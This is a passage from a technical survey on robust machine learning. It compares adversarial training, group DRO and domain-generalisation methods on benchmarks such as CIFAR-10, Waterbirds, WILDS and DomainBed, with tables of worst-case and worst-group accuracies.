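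M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst y, because a policy trained against only one may fail at other values of y and because the robust design may not be part of a saddle point. Each step trains the policy against the worst of the five and updates only that candidate. The method replaces any candidate that is too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pendulum with an unknown pole mass, the average worst-case reward was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, though each figure has a standard error of about 100.

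The full comparison used 19 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one to three uncertain parameters each. Tanabe and colleagues trained every method ten times per task and tested each policy at ten evenly spaced values of every parameter. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case reward in 13 tasks and domain randomisation in 6. For the average reward the score was exactly reversed. Five of the tasks show how much the results vary. The number after a task's name is the number of uncertain parameters, and "DR" stands for domain randomisation:

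| Task | Worst reward, M2TD3 | Worst reward, DR | Average reward, M2TD3 | Average reward, DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 2,190 | 3,700 | 3,590 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

On the pendulum, domain randomisation did well over most of the range but poorly when the pole mass was near its lower limit, a failure that an average can hide. M2TD3 corrected the failure without lowering average performance.

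For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, domain randomisation had about the same worst-case reward as M2TD3 and a much better average. When Tanabe and colleagues narrowed the range of the uncertain parameter, domain randomisation's worst reward exceeded M2TD3's average. A true min-max solution has a worst case at least as good as that of any other policy in the same class, so the search must have stopped at a poor solution here, as in the berthing study. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that the min-max optimisation needs improvement, and suggest that when performance varies little across the uncertainty set, maximising the average is likely to give a good worst case too.

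Several of the 13 wins are small compared with the variation between runs. M2TD3's critic receives the physical parameters in each episode, while the critic used for domain randomisation does not. Some of the advantage could therefore come from this extra information instead of from the adversary.

The evidence against alternating training is more consistent. Tanabe and colleagues built an alternating version and their simultaneous version on the same older learning algorithm, and the simultaneous version had the higher worst-case reward in all 19 tasks. On Ant 1 it scored 1,280, while the alternating version scored −1,240. They attribute the difference to the alternating updates, but again only the simultaneous version's critic knew the physical parameters. A third method was usually too cautious because it assumes that the parameters can change to their worst values at every time step,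 whereas they stayed fixed throughout each test episode.

### Changes that training did not simulate

In the berthing and M2TD3 experiments, the designers knew in advance which quantities could change. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, test policies on changes in mass and friction that they did not simulate during training. Their adversary adds a small error to the robot's next state, calculated as a linear function of the current state and action, without any information about mass or friction. The error is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, after rescaling each state variable by its typical variation. To prevent cycling, they train two adversaries and pick one at random for each episode.

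Ten policies were trained with each method on five MuJoCo robots, then tested with the robots' masses or the friction multiplied by a range of factors. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the adversarially trained policies kept a high reward over a wider range of masses and friction levels than ordinary policies did, and they lost little reward under the original conditions. Adversarial training had no clear benefit on HalfCheetah or Humanoid.

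Stanton and colleagues also tried random noise in place of the adversary, and an adversary that follows the gradient of the critic's predicted reward. The linear adversary gave the most consistent improvement. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the critic's gradient may point towards states where its predictions are unreliable rather than states that would harm the robot. A more precise search for the worst case can therefore make training worse if the estimated loss is wrong.

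This is stronger evidence of robustness to distribution shift than a test inside the training set, but the min-max guarantee may not explain it. The guarantee covers a change in mass only if its effect on every step stays within the adversary's limit, which seems unlikely for large changes. The score was also an average over the tested range, so a better score does not show that the worst case improved.

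The limit on the adversary may also have been chosen with some knowledge of the test. Stanton and colleagues report how different limits affect performance under the same changes in mass and friction, and note that it is hard to find one limit that works for every task. They suggest using the largest limit that does not noticeably reduce the reward under the original conditions. An engineer can apply this rule without any shifted data, but on HalfCheetah and Humanoid it produces a policy similar to the one from ordinary training.

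## Models trained against perturbed inputs and weak groups

The adversary in the berthing simulator controlled about a dozen numbers, so 100 searches could test a finished controller fairly well. An adversary that perturbs images controls many more. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, and adversarial training lets the adversary change every value slightly. In group DRO, the adversary sets only a handful of weights, and the hard part is training the network.

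### Searching for the worst perturbation

For each image in a small batch, adversarial training starts from a random change δ, with every value between −ε and ε, and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss in δ))

The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The clip function moves any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. After a few of these steps, training updates the network's parameters x with one ordinary gradient step on the changed images. Researchers call the attack on the images projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

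If δ is the exact worst case and the loss is smooth, Danskin's theorem implies that a small enough step in x also lowers the worst-case loss F. Neither condition holds for real networks, because seven steps only approximate the worst case and ReLU units make the loss non-smooth. However, Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

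Their restarts from 100,000 random points reached different maxima with similar losses. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, and the loss was lower along the straight line between any two of them. The adversary therefore has many separate attacks that work about equally well.

Similar losses do not mean that one search is enough, since a slightly higher loss can be what makes the network misclassify an image. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, then attacked it more thoroughly:

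| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained against a seven-step attack had 50.0% accuracy under that attack but 45.8% when the attack took 20 steps, so testing with the training attack overstated its accuracy by about 4 points. The training still gave real protection. For comparison, an ordinarily trained MNIST network dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, the weakest of these attacks.

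Training against a weak attack can leave a network with no robustness to a stronger one. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM. After training, it correctly classified 94% of FGSM-attacked images, but only 75% of unchanged images and none of those attacked by APGD, a stronger relative of PGD. Accuracy can be higher on attacked images than on unchanged ones only if the perturbation itself reveals the label. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure and attributed it to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise.

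The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training produced accurate networks of the same size. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

### Robust overfitting

Even a good search for the worst perturbation covers only small changes to the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed the effect of this limit in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, where they trained networks with PGD and measured the error on attacked test images throughout. The error dropped soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose again while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

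| Dataset | Largest change per value | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Limiting the overall size of the perturbation, instead of the change to each value, gave the same result on all four datasets. This rarely happens in ordinary training, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

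After the test error starts to rise, the optimiser continues to reduce F on the training images. It is therefore still making progress on the min-max problem, even though the network is getting worse at resisting attacks on new images.

The simplest remedy is to stop early and keep the network that does best under attack on images outside the training set. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached an error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10. The published error for TRADES, a later method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, was 43.4%, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES, the error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6% by the end of training. Much of the apparent progress in min-max training had therefore come from stopping at the right moment. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the stopping point,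 so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic.

Parameter penalties and common forms of data augmentation reduced the overfitting, but none clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping at some points in training, but the test error then varied widely from epoch to epoch.

### An adversary with the wrong objective

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the loss function. The error rate changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't optimize it. Both players instead use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

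The designer can rule out mistakes by lowering the cross-entropy far enough. When the network makes a mistake, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. But an adversary that raises the cross-entropy does not necessarily cause a mistake.

A version of their example with ten classes shows why. Suppose the adversary can produce either of two outputs:

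| Output | Correct class | Largest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | No |
| Second | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Yes |

An adversary that maximises the cross-entropy picks the first output and misses the mistake, even with a perfect search. This can't happen with two classes, because the cross-entropy then rises whenever the wrong class becomes more probable.

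The substitute loss can still guarantee some robustness, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it voids all such guarantees. If the largest cross-entropy over every allowed change to an image is below ln 2, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most the average of these largest losses divided by ln 2. This bound is useless when the average is above ln 2, which can easily happen if attacks often fool the network. It also requires the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

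Their remedy has the adversary maximise the margin instead, meaning the network's score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct one. The adversary searches for the best change to the image for each wrong class and uses the one that gives the largest margin. The designer then minimises the cross-entropy on the resulting image. A positive margin always means the network has misclassified the image, so a search that finds the true maximum can no longer miss a mistake. But gradient ascent on the margin can still stop at a local maximum, and the method needs one search per wrong class, or nine for each CIFAR-10 image.

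This is a bilevel problem. The two players no longer minimise and maximise the same function, so it is not a zero-sum game and the definition of a saddle point does not apply.

Robey and colleagues trained a network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including MART, another variant of PGD training, and tested each result with five attacks. A network is only as robust as its resistance to the most successful attack, so the table gives the lowest of the five accuracies:

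| Training method | Best version during training | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Margin, 10 steps | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| Margin, 20 steps | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Models trained with the margin objective are barely more robust than the best version from the older methods, but they lose almost no robustness by the end of training. Robey and colleagues infer that robust overfitting is caused by the wrong objective. If a shortage of training images were the whole explanation, the margin method should have overfitted too. But this experiment covers one network on one dataset, while Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four datasets with two kinds of perturbation.

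The margin search is also useful as a test. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, it measured accuracy within 0.17 percentage points of the accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard test. The margin search took only 30 steps from one start, while AutoAttack took 100 steps with five restarts. Because the two methods search in different ways, their agreement is better evidence that the margin search is not missing many mistakes than restarts of a single attack would be.

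### Robust accuracy on current leaderboards

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. The networks date from 2018 to 2024. Those that limit the change to each colour value had these average accuracies:

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
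|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Training against small perturbations partly protects networks from them. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 75.3% of images correctly under attack, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which was tested against a weaker attack.

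Robustness also lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture. The robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. Counting only exact matches shrinks the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points but leaves the CIFAR-10 gap about the same.

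### How group DRO changes the weights

Group DRO gives each group g a weight q_g. The adversary raises the weights of groups with a high average loss L_g by multiplying each weight by an exponential factor and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1:

q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g) / (sum over all groups h of q_h · exp(ηL_h))

A gradient step on the weighted loss then updates the network. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 0.1. One update changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stay at these values for 20 updates, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal.

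Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm shifts the weights gradually, which resembles the partial best responses that keep a saddle search from diverging. For convex losses, they prove that the average of the parameters over T steps has a worst-case loss within a constant times 1/√T of the lowest possible, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

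### Perfect training leaves nothing to reweight

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on their waterbird images and two other datasets. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model, BERT (a language model from 2018), has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually appear in contradictions, so the rarest group is pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

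The table shows test accuracy on the worst group:

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regularisation | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary regularisation | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty on parameters | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
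| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With ordinary regularisation, both methods classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. The losses are then close to zero, so weighting them has little effect, and the adversary barely changes the weights anyway. If two groups have losses of 0.001 and 0.002 and η = 0.1, each update changes the ratio of their weights by only 0.01%, so doubling it takes about 7,000 updates. The remaining errors are on new examples, since a network can memorise 56 pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others.

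Sagawa and colleagues say the unregularised models performed similarly, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points better. The theory of reweighting predicts no such difference, but this prediction applies only after very long training. Before the network fits every example, the weights can still affect the path training takes.

Regularisation prevents the network from fitting everything, so it has to fit some groups better than others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 97.6% of all training images correctly but only 35.7% of the worst group, while group DRO classified 99.1% and 97.5%. Comparing the two methods at the same level of regularisation overstates group DRO's advantage, because regularisation lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy. Compared with ERM's best result, group DRO with early stopping was still ahead in worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on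 CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

Accuracy still falls more on new data for small groups. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, it fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Minimising the worst-case training loss alone therefore did not give the best worst-group accuracy on new data from the same groups.

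A newer approach lets the adversary change the examples within each group as well as the group weights. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) first use gradient ascent to change each example so that the model's loss on it rises, with a penalty for the distance moved. They then update the group weights and the model. These changes should make it harder for a network to reach zero loss in every group, so reweighting the groups would still affect training. The experiments use financial data and a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 32 units, so they are weak evidence about large models.

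### Simple rebalancing does almost as well

Sagawa and colleagues show that balancing the groups once and then training normally can fail in theory. In their example with a nonconvex loss, every fixed weighting produces a model with a worst-group loss of 1.0, while the robust model achieves 0.6. Balancing once could still be enough if the only problem is that some groups are rare.

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the data. One discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, and the other keeps all the data but draws equally often from each group. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which BERT has to recognise toxic online comments. Worst-group test accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

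| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels in training differ significantly only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the method that discards examples keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it has the highest average. It was about seven times as fast as group DRO.

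ERM changed most from the 2019 results, rising from 60.0% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 79.7% on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues had run a similar search with fewer settings and reached only 63.7% and 47.8%. The wider search probably explains some of the difference, and if it does, careful tuning could have provided much of the apparent benefit of an adversary.

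This kind of tuning still needs group labels. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding examples. A designer who can label only a little data by group should therefore use that data to choose between models before using it to train one.

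MultiNLI gives the clearest evidence for using an adversary to weight the groups. Group DRO beat equal sampling by 8 points in the 2021 comparison and by 13 in 2019, both times with BERT. Sagawa and colleagues report that equal sampling seemed to overemphasise the rarest group, to the detriment of the others. Group DRO may prevent this because it lowers a group's weight once that group's loss is below the weighted average. Only about 7% of the training pairs have one of the negation words in the second sentence, so equal sampling has to increase their share greatly.

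On CivilComments, group DRO had no advantage, but its adversary had less information. The group labels recorded only whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, so the adversary could not give extra weight to comments about one particular identity. In both language tasks, a small model chooses between two or three labels, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models that now generate text.

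### Whether training reaches a saddle point

Stronger attacks test only whether the adversary can raise the loss. At a saddle point, the network must also be locally optimal against fixed perturbations. PGD training is not designed to meet this second condition, because it discards each perturbation after one step in x and starts the next search at random. It is closer to minimising F directly, using an approximate worst case, so we can expect it to find at most a local minimum of F.

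The most robust networks have often not converged, because engineers stop training while the worst-case training loss is still falling. Sagawa and colleagues note that the group losses of their early-stopped models had not settled. No theorem about saddle points or local minima of F explains why these networks resist the shifts they were trained against.

A ReLU network can't satisfy the curvature test for a strict saddle point either. With its parameters fixed, the network's scores are linear in the image within each of many regions of image space. The cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so within a region it never curves downwards in the perturbation, but passing the test requires it to curve strictly downwards. Any strict local worst case must therefore lie at the limit of the allowed change or on a boundary between regions. The proofs that GDA converges near a strict saddle point do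 not apply to these networks as a result.

Another obstacle is that many perturbations are equally harmful. As with other tied worst cases, an equilibrium would probably require the adversary to mix several of them, and fresh random starts only approximate such a mixture.

*A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) searches for a saddle point. Its algorithm stores a perturbation for every training image and improves it gradually as the network trains, which takes less computation than starting a new search for every batch. The paper proves convergence for losses that are convex in x and strictly concave in y, and acknowledges that deep networks do not meet these assumptions.

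The practical version for deep networks also departs from the proof. The proof requires step sizes that shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, but this version shrinks the adversary's steps exponentially, so their sum is finite. If the slopes stay bounded, the perturbations can move only a limited distance in total, and they will settle down even where the loss is still rising. Settled perturbations are therefore not evidence of a saddle point, although Esfandiari and colleagues report that the method gives good robustness with little computation.

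Strongly regularised group DRO looks more like an equilibrium. At a saddle point, every group with a positive weight has the same loss, and on Waterbirds the worst group's training accuracy was within 2 points of the average. Equal losses don't guarantee a saddle point, because further training might lower the weighted loss by letting one group's loss rise. An engineer can check for this by freezing the group weights and continuing to train. The network's parameters should stay where they are at a saddle point, but in the earlier example with losses that level off, they would drift towards fitting one of the groups.

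## Tests on naturally shifted data

Adversarial training and group DRO at least partly protect models against the perturbations and groups they train on. Natural-shift benchmarks test for broader robustness, using data from a hospital, camera or year that the uncertainty set doesn't explicitly include.

### How the benchmarks work

The designer trains a model on data from some places, periods or devices and tests it on data from others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten such datasets from real applications. In Camelyon17, the model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In iWildCam, it identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras that supplied none of its training images.

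Koh and colleagues treat the training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of domains, such as hospitals or cameras. If P_d is the distribution of data in domain d, then

training distribution = sum over d of q_d P_d

test distribution = sum over d of q′_d P_d

Group DRO's coverage bound applies when every test domain also appears in training. It does not apply to a new hospital unless that hospital's data resemble a mixture of the training hospitals' data. Of the ten datasets, only CivilComments, the online comments from the earlier comparison of rebalancing methods, is limited to known domains. Five test new domains, and four combine both kinds of shift.

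The designer also has to choose settings, such as when to stop training, without looking at the test domains. Koh and colleagues use a third set of domains for this. In iWildCam, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras.

A drop in accuracy may only mean that the test data are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where the plants grow close together. Koh and colleagues check for this by training a second model on a mixture that includes data from the test domains, then comparing both models on those domains. For wheat fields, the second model scores 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the network can learn the test fields, and most of the gap comes from the shift.

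The benchmark contains only shifts that clearly hurt the performance of models trained in the ordinary way. Koh and colleagues left out several others, including road scenes from new locations, because performance did not fall much. Their results therefore do not show how often natural shifts hurt performance.

### Group DRO against ordinary training

Group DRO beat ordinary training (ERM) on only one of the ten datasets:

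| Dataset | What the test measures | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal recognition, new cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour detection, new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic changes in cells, new laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular activity, new molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat detection, new places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
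| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst known group | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Land use from satellite images, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images, new countries, worse of town and country | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Review ratings, new reviewers, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Results on PovertyMap are correlations, and results on the other datasets are scores out of 100. On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differ only in their random choices, so the 2-point gap between ERM and group DRO means little. The gaps on FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon are also close to the variation between runs. Group DRO is clearly worse than ERM on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA.

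The exception, CivilComments, is the dataset whose test groups the adversary could already reweight. Even there, the adversary may not have caused the improvement. Two other methods, CORAL and IRM, which try to make a model's internal features behave alike in every domain, gained about 10 points. Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which draws more examples from the minority group. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later reached 72.0% on the same dataset by equal sampling alone.

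Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine methods, and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. Their ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared the two. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning, so some earlier gains over ERM may have come from weak baselines.

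Group DRO's average accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ERM, when they chose settings on held-out images from the training domains. Most of the gap comes from one dataset, DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and other styles. Separating it from the other six gives:

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, six datasets | Group DRO, six datasets | ERM, DomainNet | Group DRO, DomainNet |
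|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 71.3% | 70.9% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 67.6% | 66.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% |
| Images from the test domain | 73.6% | 74.1% | 41.6% | 34.0% |

In the last row, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz break the rule against using the test domain, but only to show how much choosing better settings could help. Group DRO is then slightly ahead on the six datasets, mostly because of a dataset of coloured digits. On DomainNet it stays more than 7 points behind however they choose the settings. This may be because its adversary concentrates on whichever style is hardest to classify, which may have little in common with the test images.

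The method of choosing settings affects accuracy more than the choice between ERM and group DRO. Changing that method moves ERM's average accuracy over all seven datasets from 63.8% to 68.9%. Results on the two benchmarks differ on which method works best without test data. In DomainBed, choosing settings on a left-out training domain works worse than choosing them on new images from all the training domains. Koh and colleagues find that separate validation domains work as well or better. The number of domains may explain the difference. Several DomainBed datasets have only four domains, one of which is kept for testing, so leaving out another removes a third of the training domains. iWildCam has 323 domains, one for each camera.

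### From small perturbations to new photographs

For adversarially trained image models, natural shifts lie further outside the uncertainty set, which contains only slightly altered copies of the training images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial attacks, and others came from natural differences between datasets. Models that were robust to the synthetic shifts were often little or no more robust to the natural ones, and most techniques for improving robustness did not help with natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

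Robustness to attacks can still carry over to new kinds of image. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several domains and attacked them in a new one. Some of the protection remained, both against actual attacks and in certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change alters a prediction. The amount that remained did not correlate well with how similar the domains looked. In a medical application, adversarial training made this protection carry over much better, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The protection reduces the damage from small perturbations in the new domain, but the model may still misclassify unaltered images there.

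According to *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), the OODRobustBench benchmark measures robust accuracy on naturally different datasets, on images with noise or blur, and under six attacks that differ from the one used in training, including one that changes an image's colours. The paper uses the benchmark to compare ways of training a small robust network to imitate a larger one, and reports that its own technique improved results against various kinds of noise and unseen attacks. Every network in the comparison had some form of adversarial training, so the results show which adversarial method transfers better but not whether such methods beat ordinary training.

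*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that one model can beat another under a mild shift and lose this advantage when the shift becomes slightly stronger. This brittleness also affects large pretrained models. A benchmark with a single test hospital measures performance at only one strength of shift.

The 2020 comparisons are hard to apply to current models, which are pretrained on much larger datasets. DomainBed mostly fine-tuned ResNet-50, and *WILDS* used similarly small models, including a compact version of BERT. Taori and colleagues' results suggest that larger datasets should help, but such datasets also make robustness harder to test. A model pretrained on images from across the web has probably already processed many sketches, so leaving sketches out of its fine-tuning data does not make them new. The 2020 results therefore cannot settle whether group DRO would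 improve such a model. The newer work on adversaries, from 2025 and 2026, cannot settle this either, because it mostly concerns smaller prediction and decision problems.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

A natural shift can change how often each input occurs or the correct answer for a given input. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, illustrate the difference with a medical example in which half the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for about 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, so an order is itself a sign of illness.

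Take a simplified model that ignores the test result and predicts illness whenever there is an order:

| Hospital | Share of tested patients who are sick | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 73% | 27% |
| More tested patients, same meaning of an order | 73% | 27% |
| Same testing rate for sick and healthy patients | 50% | 50% |

An adversary that changes only the inputs can alter the share of patients who are tested, but the model is still wrong 27% of the time among both tested and untested patients. The highest error this adversary can cause is therefore 27%, even with a perfect search. A new testing policy makes a test order uninformative and raises the error to 50%.

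Conversely, an adversarial test can miss a harmful natural shift. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% for younger patients and 40% for patients over 70, who make up 5% of the training data. Its average error is 3.9%, but it rises to 24.8% in a clinic where 60% of patients are over 70. An adversary that changes only the testing policy keeps the mix of ages fixed, so it never produces this shift.

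Adversarial training addresses changed inputs, because it alters an image slightly and keeps its label. Group DRO can cover both kinds of change, but only as far as they appear in the training groups. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one group and 90% in another, it does so between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the two. A test domain where colour usually predicts the wrong label is not one of these mixtures. The coloured digits in DomainBed pose this kind of problem, since the domain affects how the label relates to the image. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out training domains, ERM scored 34.2% on these digits and group DRO scored 32.2%, both below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

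Changes in how answers relate to inputs are a particular concern for data in tables, which lenders use for credit scoring and doctors for diagnosis. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that research on shift had given such data little attention. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 natural shifts from one place to another, based on US census data about income, moving house and public health insurance. It identifies missing information as the main difficulty, because data from one place may reveal little about how inputs relate to answers elsewhere. For example, two people with the same job and education may earn different amounts in different states because of local costs that the table leaves out, and reweighting the table's columns cannot recover that missing cause. The paper's remedy is to encode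 the meaning of each column and outside information about the place with a language model, then adapt to the new data.

### Shifts defined by their causes

One way to choose a more relevant set is to list the mechanisms that could change. Thams and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which illness and age affect whether a doctor orders a test. The adversary adds a number δ to the log-odds of an order, separately for sick and healthy patients, and keeps everything else fixed. Adding 1 for healthy patients raises their testing rate from 27% to 50%, and subtracting 1 for sick patients lowers theirs from 73% to 50%. Together, these changes give the policy in the last row of the table above.

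Limiting the size of δ keeps the shifts plausible, while a looser set can contain absurd ones. In a related example, an adversary that can pick the worst 20% of cases under each condition produces a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A designer could guard against unlimited changes in testing by dropping all test information, but the model would then be less accurate under the small changes that are more likely.

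The loss is generally not concave in δ, so a search can stop at a local maximum. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the training distribution,

average loss + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where they estimate the slopes g and the curvatures H from training data. An efficient algorithm can find the global maximum of a quadratic inside a ball, even when it curves upwards. The result is only as good as the approximation, which gets worse as δ grows.

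They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic photographs of faces. An image generator made the faces from a list of attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick, and the adversary could adjust 31 numbers that control how these attributes occur together:

| Search for the worst shift | Accuracy the search predicted | True accuracy under that shift |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 91.2% |
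| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Standard search on reweighted data | 82.1% | 88.9% |

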